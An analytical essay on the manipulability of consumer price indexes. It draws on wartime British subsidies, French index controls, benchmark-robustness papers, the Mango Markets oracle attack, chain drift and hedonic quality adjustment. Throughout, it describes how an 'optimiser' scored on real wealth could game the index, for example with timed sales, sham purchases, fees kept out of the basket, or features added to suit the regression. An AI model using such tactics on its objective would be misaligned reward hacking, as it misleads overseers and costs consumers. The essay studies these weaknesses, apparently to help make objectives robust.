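When Britain entered the Second World War, its price index was unusually easy to lower with subsidies. *Is there anything real about real wages?* (Searle, 2014) describes how the index was still based on working-class spending from before 1914. Food had a weight of 60 percent, although a survey of 1937–38 found that working-class households spent only 38.8 percent of their budgets on it. Sliding-scale wage agreements, which raised pay automatically when the index rose, covered 1.5 million workers in 1939 and 2.5 million by June 1944.

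Prices jumped when war broke out, and ministers feared that prices and wages would push each other up. They first tried to break the link between wages and the index, but the unions refused, so the government set out to control the index with subsidies instead. In February 1940, the Chancellor of the Exchequer said the subsidies cost £50 million a year and had prevented a 12-point rise in the food index (Waikato Times, *Cost of Living*, 1940). In the 1941 Budget speech, a later Chancellor told Parliament that the cost had reached about £100 million and promised to hold the whole index at 125 to 130 percent of its pre-war level (Hansard, 1941).

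The government kept this promise. Two years later the Chancellor reported in Hansard (1943) that the index had never been more than 30 percent above the pre-war level. Ernest Bevin, the Minister of Labour, estimated in Hansard (1942) that without the food subsidies the index would have been about 10 percent higher.

It is harder to say how much of this was a real reduction in the cost of living. *The Problem of Price Stabilisation*, a memorandum by the Economic Section of the War Cabinet Secretariat, reported that wholesale prices rose by 53 percent between September 1939 and February 1941, while the index rose by 27 percent. It linked the gap to the heavy weight of subsidised food in the index. This comparison probably exaggerates the distortion, because retail prices include rent and wages and so usually rise by a smaller percentage than wholesale prices. Shoppers also did pay the lower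 food prices, and people whose incomes had not kept up with the war benefited most.

Searle reports a 1947 calculation that removing the food subsidies would have raised the official index by 20.5 percent, but would have raised an index with weights based on 1937–38 spending by only 10.5 percent. So about half of the effect came from giving food more weight than it had in people's spending. An official review in 1943 accepted that the index was obsolete but advised against replacing it, because a broader one would reveal how much prices had risen and would be impossible to hold down with subsidies.

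*Food* (Hammond, 1951), the first volume of the official history of wartime food policy, describes how officials managed the index day to day. When milk was about to become more expensive, the Ministry of Food took a penny a pound off sugar to compensate. In 1942 cheaper clothing threatened to push the index too low, so the Treasury asked for higher food prices. Bread, bacon and butter all became more expensive within a few months. That November the food index was 62.56 percent above its 1914 level, just high enough for officials to publish the 63 they wanted.

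The government also sought changes to how the index was measured. New potatoes cost more than old ones and pushed up the index in July, so the Ministry of Labour agreed to replace its simple average of the two prices with one that gave more weight to old potatoes. Hammond considers this a better statistical method, and it probably was, but the government asked for it because it lowered the index. Officials later proposed publishing the index quarterly, which would have let them skip the July figure, but the trade unions opposed the change and it didn't happen.

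A small movement in the index could be worth a great deal. In 1944 Bevin warned that if it passed 203 (with 1914 as 100), wage increases of about £40 million would follow automatically. An optimiser that earns a bonus for reaching a target in real terms would face a similar threshold. Just below the target, it could gain from a subsidy that the W > CT rule would reject.

The policy was hard to end. By 1947 the subsidies cost £1 million a day, and withdrawing them would have set off the wage increases they were meant to prevent. To get around this, the government introduced a new index in June 1947, in which food had a weight of only 34.8 percent. An optimiser scored on repeated readings could face the same problem, since ending a subsidy raises the index at the next reading.

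### France's minimum wage

French governments relied more on price controls, which can cost the state much less because the sellers bear the loss. From July 1952, the law raised the minimum wage automatically whenever the price index had risen 5 percent since the last adjustment. In 1957 the government lowered the trigger to 2 percent but also introduced a special index for the purpose, according to *Du SMIG au SMIC* (Gautié, 2020), a history of the minimum wage. This index covered 179 items, against more than 210 in the general index, and was supposed to represent the spending of an unmarried labourer in the Paris region. Gautié considers it easier to manipulate than the general one. During the 1963 anti-inflation plan, the government managed to influence the prices of 90 of the 179 items.

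The special index rose more slowly than the general one. While the special index was in use, from 1957 to 1966, governments sometimes raised the minimum wage by more than it required. Yet measured by the general index, the minimum wage bought no more in 1967 than in 1955. Price controls may not have caused the whole difference, since the prices in a poor labourer's basket could have risen more slowly anyway. But the government had chosen the basket and set many of the prices in it, and it benefited from a low figure.

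Jany-Catrice (2021) writes in *Derrière les chiffres de l'inflation* that French governments had been freezing the prices of goods in the index since the 1950s, to slow the inflation figure more than inflation itself. The statistics agency, INSEE, responded by keeping the list of items secret. De Peretti and Touchelay (2023), in *Statistiques publiques et débat démocratique*, credit this secrecy and the lower inflation that followed the 1963 plan with ending the dispute, which doesn't show how much the secrecy achieved alone. Jany-Catrice points out that the secrecy also meant outsiders could no longer see what was in the index.

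A price freeze may only postpone an increase. According to CRÉDOC (1958), a French research centre on household consumption, French prices were steady from January to September 1957 and rose in the last three months of the year. The table in IPP's *Salaire minimum garanti* shows that the minimum wage then rose three times in the first half of 1958, and by June was about 12 percent higher than in the previous August. Prices would follow this pattern if a government held them down and then released them, although an ordinary burst of inflation could also cause it. A delay of a few months would be enough to help an optimiser whose score is read only once.

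The W > CT threshold does not apply to an optimiser that can get prices frozen, because other people pay for the lower prices. Such an optimiser needs political influence or control over sellers instead of great wealth.

### Moving the cost outside the basket

An optimiser can also recover the cost of a subsidy by charging more for something that the index leaves out or underweights. The British government did this. Searle reports that its economic advisers expected subsidies on the goods in the index to raise the prices of other goods, which would bring in more tax. Tobacco had only a small weight in the index, and Hammond notes that the tobacco tax alone raised more than all the food subsidies cost.

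Suppose an optimiser sells groceries to households and software to businesses. It could cut its grocery prices by a total of $1 billion a month and raise its software prices, which the consumer price index doesn't cover, by the same amount. If its sales volumes didn't change, the index would fall by about 0.06 percent at no cost to the optimiser, so the change would raise its score at any level of wealth. The businesses might eventually pass the higher cost on to shoppers, but the optimiser could already have been scored by then.

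Fees offer a similar opportunity. A landlord could reduce the rent by $100 a month and charge each tenant $1,200 a year to stay on a list of approved residents. If the agency records only the rent, the index falls while the tenant pays the same amount. A careful agency will try to count compulsory fees, but it can count only the ones it finds out about.

People may also have to spend more time shopping. Suppose a loaf of bread falls from $3 to $2, but shoppers now have to queue for half an hour. The recorded price has fallen by a third, but someone who values an hour at $10 gives up the equivalent of $7 for the loaf, more than twice as much as before.

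Wartime Britain had many shortages of this kind. Hammond explains that when the government held a price below the level at which supply met demand, queues and under-the-counter sales replaced high prices. Sellers also had less reason to transport scarce goods, so home-produced eggs and rabbits disappeared from the larger towns. In December 1940 the government began subsidising oatmeal and advertised it as a healthy food, and shops soon ran out.

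Rationing reduces the problem by limiting how much each person can buy at the low price, which also limits the cost of the subsidy. A private optimiser could get much the same result by limiting each customer to one discounted item. Sales would then grow less, and the threshold would stay closer to CT.

The BLS usually fills in missing prices from those of similar products, so a shortage does not raise the index directly. If the products that run out are the ones whose prices would have risen most, the index will be too low. The optimiser could then get a high score while its owner is unable to buy some of the goods in the basket.

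## Choosing the formula that combines the prices

The cost of an attack can depend on the index formula. A statistics agency needs formulas to combine prices from the same date and to link one date to the next, and an optimiser can exploit either step.

### Means and medians under attack

Suppose an agency records 101 prices for the same bottle of olive oil, all $10, and an optimiser wants to lower the combined figure to $9. The table shows the fewest prices it would have to alter and, separately, the smallest total reduction it would have to make.

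| Method | Fewest prices altered | Smallest total cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 11 | $101 |
| Mean of the middle 51 prices | 31 | $76 |
| Median | 51 | $51 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | $10 |

The arithmetic mean falls by $1 whenever the prices fall by $101 in total, however the optimiser divides up the cut. Cutting ten prices to zero would remove only $100, so the optimiser has to alter at least eleven. The median doesn't move until the optimiser has altered 51 prices, but cutting each of them by $1 is then enough. A trimmed mean, which drops the lowest and highest prices and averages the rest, lies between the two.

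The safest formula depends on what limits the optimiser. The median is much better than the mean against an optimiser that can bribe a few shopkeepers to report any price. But if the optimiser is a wholesaler that can slightly lower the price in any shop it chooses, it could lower the median more easily than the mean, because it would only have to supply half the shops rather than all of them.

The geometric mean multiplies the 101 prices together and takes the 101st root. Cutting a single price to about a fortieth of a cent lowers the mean by 10 percent. The BLS mostly uses geometric means within its 7,776 cells, which average about a dozen prices each. If one price out of twelve falls to a tenth of its old level and the analysts accept it, the geometric mean falls by 17 percent, whereas an arithmetic mean of the price changes would fall by 7.5 percent.

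The damage to the national index is small because the BLS combines the cells arithmetically. An average cell has a weight of about 0.013 percent, so even if its figure fell to zero, the index would fall by only that much.

An index that used geometric averages at every level would have no such floor. With fixed weights, a good with a weight of 1 percent could halve the index if its price fell by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. No shop would charge such a price, but a corrupted database could contain one. Rejecting any fall to less than a tenth of the previous price wouldn't solve the problem, since thirty successive falls to exactly a tenth would also halve the index. The agency would have to limit how far a price can fall in total. Diewert (2021) gives similar advice about the Törnqvist index, which is also geometric, and notes that the index theorist Correa Walsh warned in 1901 that geometric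 averages become untrustworthy when one price moves too far.

### What it costs to alter a price

In *From Means to Medians*, Hernando-Veciana (2026) works out which formula is hardest to manipulate when altering prices costs money. The paper models a financial benchmark, a published figure that summarises the prices in a market. A manipulator pays a fixed cost for each price altered and a variable cost that grows with the size of the change. One benchmark is better than another if the minimum cost of moving it by a given amount is higher.

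If manipulating a price has no fixed cost, and each further dollar off the price costs more than the last, the mean is the hardest benchmark to move. The cheapest way to move the mean is then to shift every price by the same amount. That would shift any sensible benchmark just as far, so no sensible benchmark can cost more to move than the mean. (A benchmark is "sensible" here if it equals the central price whenever the prices are spread symmetrically around it.) If there are only fixed costs, the median is the hardest to move, because the manipulator has to pay to change half the prices.

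A trimmed mean can be more expensive to manipulate than either the mean or the median when the optimiser pays both for each price it alters and for the size of the change. Suppose 101 olive oil prices are all $10, and altering one costs $12 plus the square of the change in dollars. Lowering the result to $9 then costs about $700 for the mean, $663 for the median and $808 for the mean of the middle 51 prices. It costs only $112 for the geometric mean, because the optimiser can cut a single price almost to zero.

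Hernando-Veciana's formula for the share of prices to drop at each end is

τ = ½ × [1 − c′(2Δ) / c̄(2Δ)].

Here Δ is the shift the manipulator wants, c′(2Δ) is the cost of altering a price by one more dollar when it has already been altered by 2Δ, and c̄(2Δ) is the average cost per dollar of altering one price by 2Δ, including the fixed cost. In the example, Δ is $1, c′ is 4 and c̄ is (12 + 4)/2 = 8, so the agency should drop a quarter of the prices at each end. With a fixed cost of $100, it should drop 46 percent at each end, which is close to using the median. With a fixed cost of $4 or less, no trimmed mean beats the ordinary mean.

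The proof of this formula assumes that all the prices were equal before the attack. That is a reasonable approximation for a currency or a share, which many people trade at almost the same price, but a poor one for bread. The formula also requires the designer to know how large a shift to guard against and what it costs to alter a price.

Hernando-Veciana shows that the benchmark should give more weight to prices that are harder to alter. If there are only fixed costs, for example, the best benchmark is a median weighted by the fixed cost of altering each price. A price index can do this only to a limited extent, because its weights are supposed to reflect what people buy. An index that gave most of its weight to rents because they were hard to falsify would be harder to manipulate, but it would no longer measure the cost of living.

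Using a median for the whole index has a similar problem. If food makes up 40 percent of spending and its price doubles while other prices stay the same, a weighted median of the price changes would show no inflation. It would also give an optimiser no credit for making food genuinely cheaper. Medians and trimmed means are better suited to combining prices for the same product, where an outlier is more likely to be an error or an attack.

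### Mango Markets

Hernando-Veciana uses the two kinds of cost to explain why benchmarks are usually means in traditional finance and medians in decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain run loans and trades. A manipulator there can briefly borrow a huge sum, so a large change in a price may cost little more than a small one, but getting each transaction placed at the right moment can be expensive.

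The best-known attack of this kind was on Mango Markets, a platform for trading and borrowing cryptocurrency. It valued its users' holdings with an oracle, a program that brings outside prices onto a blockchain. The oracle averaged the prices on three other exchanges (Willkie, 2023).

The CFTC (2023), the US derivatives regulator, alleged that in October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg opened two anonymous accounts at Mango Markets. He used them to build large positions in a contract that rose in value with the price of MNGO, the platform's own token. He then quickly bought MNGO on the three exchanges that fed the oracle. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Action Against Decentralized Digital Asset Manipulation Is First of Its Kind* (2023), the oracle's price rose more than 13-fold in 30 minutes. Eisenberg borrowed against his paper gains. Hernando-Veciana reports that he used $10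 million in the operation and withdrew over $116 million. By January 2023 MNGO had fallen about 90 percent from its peak, according to the SEC (2023), the US securities regulator.

A median would probably not have stopped Eisenberg, because moving the median of three sources requires moving only two of them, and he was buying on all three. The main weakness was that it took very little money to move the token's price, while the platform would lend a large amount based on that price. An optimiser with a large fortune is in a similar position if its deflator depends on products that few people buy. It could also use Eisenberg's method to raise its nominal wealth, by driving up the price of a thinly traded asset that it owns.

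The law may not be much of a deterrent. A jury convicted Eisenberg, but Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a judge vacated two of the convictions and acquitted him on a third charge. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that the ruling depended largely on whether prosecutors could bring the case in New York. But the judge also found, on the wire fraud charge, that Eisenberg had made no material misrepresentation. Someone who moves an index with real purchases at real prices might have the same defence.

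### Weighting prices by the amount sold

In *Robust Benchmark Design*, Duffie and Dworczak (2014) study how much weight a benchmark should give to a trade of a given size. In their model, a trader who wants to move the benchmark has to buy or sell at a bad price, so a larger trade costs more to distort. The best weights are close to zero for the smallest trades, because those are so cheap to distort, then rise with size and level off. Duffie and Dworczak mention a tactic reported among oil traders, who would offer a small amount at a loss to drive down the published price and then buy shiploads at the lower price.

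The weights level off as trades get larger, so that the benchmark doesn't depend too heavily on the traders with the most to gain. But if a trader can secretly split one large trade into several medium-sized ones, this protection fails, and the best formula of this type weights each price by the amount traded.

Jarrow and Li (2022) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, volume weights encourage manipulation by a large trader and equal weights discourage it. The disagreement seems to be about whether a large volume is mainly an expense for the manipulator or a source of influence. For consumer prices it could be either. Subsidising a popular product is expensive, but a firm that owns the product can sell a lot of it at little cost.

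Duffie and Dworczak don't analyse medians or any other formula in which a price's weight depends on the price itself, so their results are compatible with Hernando-Veciana's. To protect the index against discounts on unpopular brands, an agency could give almost no weight to products with few sales and use a trimmed mean for the rest. Neither paper tests this combination.

No weights of this kind can prevent manipulation if the gain from moving the benchmark is large enough compared with the cost of manipulation and the size and number of trades. This result matters more for a large optimiser, because its gain grows with its fortune while the number of loaves sold in a country stays roughly the same.

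### False quantities

Several index formulas use quantities as well as prices, which gives an optimiser something else to falsify. Suppose a good accounts for 1 percent of spending. In one attack, the optimiser divides the good's recorded price by a thousand and leaves the recorded quantity unchanged. In another, it changes the unit from kilograms to grams, which divides the recorded price by a thousand and multiplies the recorded quantity by a thousand. Nothing else changes in either case, and the true index is 1.

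| Formula | False price only | False unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laspeyres | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Fisher | 0.990 | 0.300 |
| Törnqvist | 0.966 | 0.933 |

The Laspeyres index uses only the old quantities, so the good can never lower it by more than its 1 percent weight. The Fisher index is just as safe against the false price but collapses under the false unit, because it averages the Laspeyres index with the Paasche index, which uses the new quantity, and the false unit makes that quantity look enormous. The Törnqvist index uses shares of spending, which the false unit doesn't change.

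Something like this happened by accident in the British shopping data that Fox and colleagues used. The recorded quantities of three flavoured milk products changed sharply in one month, possibly because the units changed, while spending on them stayed about the same. That month, a price index for flavoured milk fell by 2.5 percent under the Törnqvist formula, 43 percent under the Fisher formula and 7 percent under the related Walsh formula.

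Index theorists have usually chosen between these formulas on grounds other than resistance to manipulation. Diewert lists 20 tests that a good formula should pass, such as not depending on the units of measurement. The Fisher index passes all 20 and the Törnqvist index passes 11, although the Törnqvist does best on a different list of tests. The tests cover how formulas behave on correct data, so a formula can do well on them and still be easy to attack. Fox and colleagues lean towards the Törnqvist because it is less sensitive to outliers. This is a good reason to prefer it if the optimiser can alter units, but not if it can only alter prices.

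### Chain drift

A formula that works well for two dates can fail when an agency uses it over many months. Ideally, an index would pass the circularity test, which requires that

P(0,2) = P(0,1) × P(1,2),

where P(0,1) is the index from date 0 to date 1. The change over two months should be the same whether the agency compares the dates directly or goes through the month in between. An index that passes has no chain drift, so it returns to 1 when all prices return to where they began.

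Suppose households buy washing powder and one other good, whose price never changes. Washing powder normally costs $1 and takes half their spending. In month 1 it is half price, so households stock up. In month 2 the price returns to normal, but they are still using up what they bought. By month 3 their purchases are also back to normal.

| Month | Price of washing powder | Share of spending | Chained Törnqvist index | Multilateral index |
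| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1.00 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | $0.50 | 0.8 | 0.637 | 0.654 |
| 2 | $1.00 | 0.2 | 0.901 | 0.974 |
| 3 | $1.00 | 0.5 | 0.901 | 1.000 |

The Törnqvist index weights each price change by the average of the good's shares in the two months. When the price halves, the weight is (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65, which multiplies the index by 0.5^0.65 = 0.637. When the price doubles again, the weight is (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5, which multiplies the index by 2^0.5 = 1.414. The chained index ends at 0.901, about 10 percent too low, and stays there. After seven such cycles it would be at 0.48, although every price would be back at its starting level.

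The share during the sale cancels out. If the sale multiplies the price by r, and the good's share of spending is s₀ before the sale and s₂ just after it, each cycle multiplies the index by

r^((s₀ − s₂)/2).

An optimiser therefore needs people to buy less after the sale than before it. *Combining Hedonic with Multilateral Indexes for Turnover and Chain Drift* (Kurtzon, 2025) explains that stockpiling produces this pattern on its own. An optimiser that owned a supermarket would only have to hold deep, short sales of things that keep well. Each sale might cost as much as a subsidy, but it would lower the index permanently, whereas the fall in a fixed-basket index would end with the sale. The supermarket could also recover some of the cost by charging slightly more between sales.

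If an agency gets its quantities from shops, the optimiser could also buy from itself. Suppose a good really accounts for 1 percent of spending, and sham purchases raise this to 3 percent in the month before a half-price sale. If the share is back at 1 percent just after the sale, the index ends up 0.7 percent lower. In the US this would take about $34 billion of sham sales, which would be hard to hide, but a smaller fraud would lower the index roughly in proportion. An agency that got its quantities from households would be safer.

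The direction of the drift depends on the formula. A chained Laspeyres index that gave each good half the weight in every month would fall by 25 percent when the price of washing powder halved and rise by 50 percent when it doubled. It would end at 1.125 times its starting level, which would lower the optimiser's score. People could still push such an index down, but they would typically have to buy more of the goods that had become more expensive.

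### Drift in real data

Fox and colleagues measured chain drift using the purchases of about 30,000 British households a year from 2012 to 2019. The households scanned the barcodes of the food, drink, toiletries and other everyday goods they brought home, and the data covered more than 300 million transactions in 178 categories. A monthly chained Törnqvist index fell by 16 percent over the eight years, whereas a multilateral index, which avoids chain drift by comparing every month with every other month, rose by 2.5 percent.

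An optimiser that held $1,000 throughout would have scored 1,190 with the chained index and 976 with the multilateral one. As far as anyone knows, nobody was trying to manipulate these prices. The chained index fell by more than half in ten categories and drifted upwards in 22, with some of the largest upward drifts in apples, pears and citrus fruit. The drift in fruit fits the stockpiling explanation, since fruit doesn't keep as well as washing powder, though the seasons probably matter too.

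Going back to a fixed comparison with the first month is also a problem because, in the typical category, only 32 percent of spending in December 2019 was on products that people had also bought in January 2012. Fox and colleagues also tried linking each month to the earlier month with the most similar prices, instead of to the previous month. This reduced the drift only slightly, partly because the most similar month was often the previous one.

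Chain drift is much smaller in the chained index that the BLS publishes. The BLS estimates that drift added about 0.11 percent a year to the index between 1999 and 2017, or 2.1 percent in total. This is probably because the BLS uses the chained formula to combine broad categories of goods, in which sales on individual products have largely averaged out. An optimiser would have to move the price of a whole category up and down to exploit the formula, which is much harder than holding a sale on one brand.

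### Multilateral indexes and splicing

The multilateral index that Fox and colleagues prefer is known as the CCDI index, after the initials of four economists. With T months of data, it defines the price level in month t as

Pₜ = [P(1,t) × P(2,t) × … × P(T,t)]^(1/T),

where P(1,t) is the Törnqvist index from month 1 to month t, and so on. The agency then divides each month's level by the level in the first month. Because each month has a single level, a comparison between two months is the same by any route.

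In the washing powder example, the multilateral index returns to exactly 1 in month 3. In month 2, however, it is 0.974, even though both prices are the same as in month 0, because the index depends on spending shares and households' shopping was still unusual that month. Repeating the sale would not push the index down without limit, but an optimiser that knew the measurement date could time a sale for the month before and gain 2.7 percent.

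Multilateral indexes also need revising each time a new month is added. At the end of month 2, with only three months to compare, the formula would have given 0.660 for month 1 and 0.966 for month 2. Adding month 3 changes these to 0.654 and 0.974. Statistics agencies are reluctant to revise a published index. The designer of an objective could accept revisions, but the optimiser's score would then remain provisional, and the optimiser could change an old score by changing later prices.

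Agencies avoid revising published figures by splicing. They calculate the multilateral index over a window of fixed length, such as the latest 25 months. Each month, they move the window forward by one month, recalculate the index, and use the result to extend the published series. In the simplest version, they apply the latest month's percentage change in the new window to the last published figure.

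This brings back some of the drift, because each monthly change now comes from a different window. If the washing powder sale is the only one for several years, the published index ends at 0.966 instead of 0.901 when the window is three months long, and at 0.996 when it is 25 months long. In this example, a window of three or more months divides the drift (measured in logarithms) by the number of months in the window.

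Results from real data are less consistent. Fox and colleagues found that a 25-month window worked well, especially if the agency averaged over every possible month for joining the old and new windows. With that averaging, the median drift was about 1.3 percentage points over eight years. Kurtzon studied 14 categories of goods in US grocery stores and drugstores from 2001 to 2012, and found that drift in several of them, including coffee and yogurt, got worse as the window grew beyond 3 to 11 months. It began to shrink only when the window was at least two years long, and disappeared only when the window covered all twelve years. An agency therefore can't assume that a slightly longer window is safer.

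In the British data, drift was largest in categories where new products often replaced old ones. Drift over eight years was about 0.17 points larger for each additional percentage point of spending on products nobody had bought the year before. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a manufacturer could increase drift by replacing its products more often.

### Which formulas always return to the start

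There is a theorem about which formulas pass the circularity test. Diewert considers formulas that use the prices and quantities of two dates and have some basic properties. The index must be positive and continuous, equal 1 if no price has changed, double if all current prices double, rise if current prices rise, and not depend on the units of measurement. The only formula of this kind that also passes the circularity test is

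P = ∏ (p₁/p₀)^α,

where each good has its own weight α and the weights never change. Konüs and Byushgens first proposed this formula in 1926.

The theorem implies that every other formula with these properties fails the circularity test, so some sequence of prices and quantities returns to its starting point while the chained index does not. If the index ends up lower, an optimiser that can repeat the sequence can push it as close to zero as it likes. If the index ends up higher, the optimiser can run the sequence backwards. This works for the Fisher and Törnqvist indexes because swapping the two dates turns either index into its reciprocal. An agency therefore can't avoid the problem by finding a better formula for comparing two months.

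In practice, the optimiser has to control quantities as well as prices, and households may not buy the quantities it needs. The half-price sale is dangerous because households stockpile during it, which helps the optimiser without their knowing it. Many other sequences would require people to buy things in an order they have no reason to follow.

The fixed-basket index also passes the circularity test. It falls outside the theorem because it uses one list of quantities for every date instead of a separate list for each. When the agency multiplies two comparisons, the cost of the list in the middle month cancels, so temporary sales have no lasting effect on the index. The fixed-basket index also limits how far any one good can lower it, unlike the geometric formula of Konüs and Byushgens.

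A fixed-basket index is therefore the safest of these formulas against the attacks considered here. But its basket goes out of date, so agencies update the basket every year or so and link the new index to the old one. Diewert notes that the linked index can again fail to return to 1 when prices return to their original levels.

The month of the link is the best time to attack. Suppose a good has a weight of 10 percent in the old basket and 8 percent in the new one, and the optimiser halves its price for that month only. The index falls 5 percent under the old basket. When the price returns to normal, the index rises only 4.2 percent under the new basket, so it ends up 1 percent too low.

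If a good's weight in the index is rising, the optimiser can do the reverse and raise its price. Suppose the weight goes from 8 to 10 percent and the price doubles for the month of the link. The index rises 8 percent on the old basket, then falls 9.1 percent on the new one when the price returns to normal, and ends up 1.8 percent too low. If the optimiser owns the seller and customers cannot buy elsewhere, it could even profit from the attack.

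## Adjusting for quality, new products and changed tastes

All of these formulas compare a product's price at one date with its price at another, but shops often stop selling the product in between. The National Academies' *At What Price?* (2002) cites an estimate, based on 1995 data, that the BLS had to replace about 4 percent of its sampled products each month, or about 30 percent a year. Each replacement requires a judgement about how much better or worse the new product is. An optimiser that can sway those judgements can lower the index even if nobody pays less.

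### Replacing a product

When the old and new products seem the same, the agency counts the whole difference in price as a price change, so a maker could lower the index by reducing quality in ways that are hard to see. If a $100 jacket returns next season at $85 with a thinner lining that the analyst misses, the agency records a 15 percent price fall.

The overlap method makes the opposite assumption. The agency records the prices of both products in a month when both are on sale, and treats the whole difference as a difference in quality, on the reasoning that nobody would pay more for a product that wasn't worth it. If the old phone costs $1,000 that month and the new one $1,200, the new one counts as 20 percent better, and replacing the old phone with it doesn't move the index.

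A maker could launch the same phone in a new case at $1,200, wait for the agency to switch, and then cut the price to $1,000. The agency would record a fall of 17 percent, although $1,000 buys the same phone as before. This would work even if hardly anyone bought the phone at $1,200, since an agency without sales figures wouldn't know. However, it would lower the US index slowly, because the BLS uses overlap when it rotates its sample, which happens once every four years for most products.

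A maker that wants to charge 15 percent more could redesign its product so thoroughly that the analyst gives up comparing it with the old version. The BLS would then impute the price change from other products, and the increase would never enter the index. The BLS can partly remedy this by imputing only from other products that were also replaced, since prices often rise when products are replaced. Williams's *Twenty-one years of adjustments for quality change in the U.S. Consumer Price Index* finds that item replacement and this type of imputation have a large effect on the index, while explicit quality adjustments have a modest one. An optimiser may therefore gain more from influencing the decision about whether two products are comparable than from influencing the adjustment itself.

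When the BLS explicitly adjusts vehicle prices for quality, it starts from what the new features cost the manufacturer and adds a markup. A carmaker that overstated those costs would make its cars look cheaper in the index. The BLS uses hedonic regression for televisions, clothing, appliances, and phone and internet services.

Suppose an agency collects the prices and specifications of many phones and finds that this equation fits them best:

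price = 400 + 100 × (number of camera lenses) + 150 × (storage ÷ 128 GB)

A phone with three lenses and 256 GB of storage costs $1,000, as the equation predicts. Its successor also costs $1,000 but has a fourth lens and 384 GB, for which the equation predicts $1,250. The agency judges the new phone 25 percent better, so its adjusted price falls to 1,000/1.25 = $800, a drop of 20 percent. If phones have a weight of 2 percent, the index falls by 0.4 percent.

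If the maker does this every year for ten years, the adjusted price ends at 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent of its original level. A fixed-basket index falls by about 1.8 percent in total and can never fall by more than 2 percent, the weight of phones in the basket. A chained index in which phones keep a constant 2 percent share falls by 0.4 percent every year, or about 3.9 percent over ten years, and keeps falling for as long as the maker continues.

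The actual weight of phones in the US index is smaller. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gave telephone hardware, together with calculators and a few other items, a weight of 0.421 percent in December 2024. A 20 percent fall in the adjusted price of all these items would lower the index by about 0.08 percent. That would still be worth about $800 million a year to an optimiser with a $1 trillion fortune.

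### Exploiting the regression

A maker that knows the equation can add features that are in it and save money on those that aren't. Suppose the fourth lens and the extra storage cost the maker $20 per phone, and most buyers never use them. The maker could recover the $20 by fitting a smaller battery, since battery size isn't in the equation. Buyers would pay the same $1,000 for a phone that many of them like less, and the agency would record a 20 percent fall in price.

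The index is easier to manipulate because the coefficients in a hedonic regression are correlations. Phones with more lenses may tend to have better screens. If the equation leaves out screens, part of the $100 it assigns to each lens is what buyers pay for the better screen. A maker that adds a lens but keeps the old screen is then credited with improving both. Matsumoto and Stockburger warn that a hedonic regression badly specified by honest mistake can do worse than no quality adjustment at all.

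Markets provide some protection. If buyers don't care about a fourth lens, phones with one won't sell for more, and the coefficient will shrink the next time the agency estimates the equation. The maker would then have to find another characteristic that the equation overvalues. But a large maker sets many of the prices in the regression. It could list several four-lens phones at high prices and sell almost none of them, which would keep the coefficient high if the agency gives every model the same weight. Weighting by sales would make this much harder.

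Hedonic adjustment doesn't always lower an index. Matsumoto and Stockburger note that new features are often worth less than the increase in price, so the adjusted price still rises. For clothing, though, analysts' judgement has tended to lower the index. Brown and Stockburger (2006), in *Item replacement and quality change in apparel price indexes*, simulated the US clothing indexes without the analysts' interventions, including hedonic adjustments, and found that the indexes would have tended to rise more or fall less.

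### New products

Some new products have no predecessor to compare them with. In theory, the agency should treat such a product as if it had already been on sale at its reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy it. The product's arrival then counts as a fall from the reservation price to the price in the shops.

Nobody observes reservation prices, because the product has no price before the launch and no seller afterwards raises the price until the last customer leaves. Economists have to extend a demand curve far beyond the data, and their estimate depends on the shape they assume. Suppose a new drink sells 100 bottles a day at $2 and 50 bottles at $3. A straight line through these points reaches zero sales at $4. At a price of $2, the buyers' total gain, meaning the most they would have paid minus what they did pay, is $100 a day. A curve on which every 1 percent increase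 in price reduces sales by about 1.7 percent fits the two points equally well. It never reaches zero, so the reservation price is infinite, and the gain is about $282 a day.

A common shortcut, devised by the economist Robert Feenstra in 1994, assumes a curve of the second kind. It multiplies an index of the continuing products by

(λ₁/λ₀)^(1/(σ − 1)).

Here λ₁ is the share of current spending that goes to products that were also on sale before, and λ₀ is the share of earlier spending that went to products still on sale now. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch between products when relative prices change. If new products take 10 percent of spending and nothing disappears, λ₁ is 0.9 and λ₀ is 1. The index falls by 5 percent if σ is 3 and by 2 percent if σ is 6.

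An optimiser could exploit this formula with trivial new products. A cereal maker could launch its existing cereals in new boxes, persuade shops to give them the best shelves, and withdraw the old boxes once almost nobody was buying them. If the new boxes took 10 percent of cereal sales, the cereal index would fall by 5 percent (with σ at 3), and the maker could then repeat the process. There should be no correction, because the old and new boxes are perfect substitutes and the σ between them is infinite, but the formula uses one σ for the whole category.

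Official indexes are safe from this because they leave out reservation prices, as Fox and colleagues note. The BLS adds new varieties, such as electric bicycles and plant-based mince, when it rotates its sample, but products that fit no existing category, such as smartwatches, are harder to include. It misses any price change between a product's launch and its entry into the sample. An optimiser would therefore get no credit in the deflator for inventing a product people loved, although it would get credit for improving an existing one, for example by adding a fourth camera lens.

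### Estimates of the bias

Recent research has tried to apply hedonic methods to thousands of products at once. *Quality Adjustment at Scale* (Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2025) compares hedonic methods with methods based on demand models, such as Feenstra's, and favours hedonic regression combined with up-to-date spending weights. *Using Machine Learning to Construct Hedonic Price Indices* (Cafarella, Ehrlich and colleagues) uses a neural network to value the characteristics of US food products. Quality adjustment lowered measured total food inflation between 2007 and 2015 from 5.9 to 2.8 percent, a large correction for a category in which quality seems to change slowly.

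A neural network may be more exposed to manipulation than a short equation. If it learns from makers' product descriptions, an optimiser could test many descriptions and use the ones the network overvalues. The agency would also find it harder to explain why a particular description was worth so much.

For the US index as a whole, the main estimates are smaller. Matsumoto and Stockburger report Williams's calculation that explicit quality adjustments outside housing lower the index by only 0.04 percentage points a year. That figure doesn't include the quality improvements that the adjustments miss. Lebow and Rudd estimated in 2003 that missed quality change and new goods made measured inflation 0.37 points a year too high. In 1996 the Boskin Commission, a group of economists advising the US Senate, had put the figure at 0.6 points. The BLS has since extended explicit adjustment to more categories,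 but people now spend more on services, which are harder to adjust.

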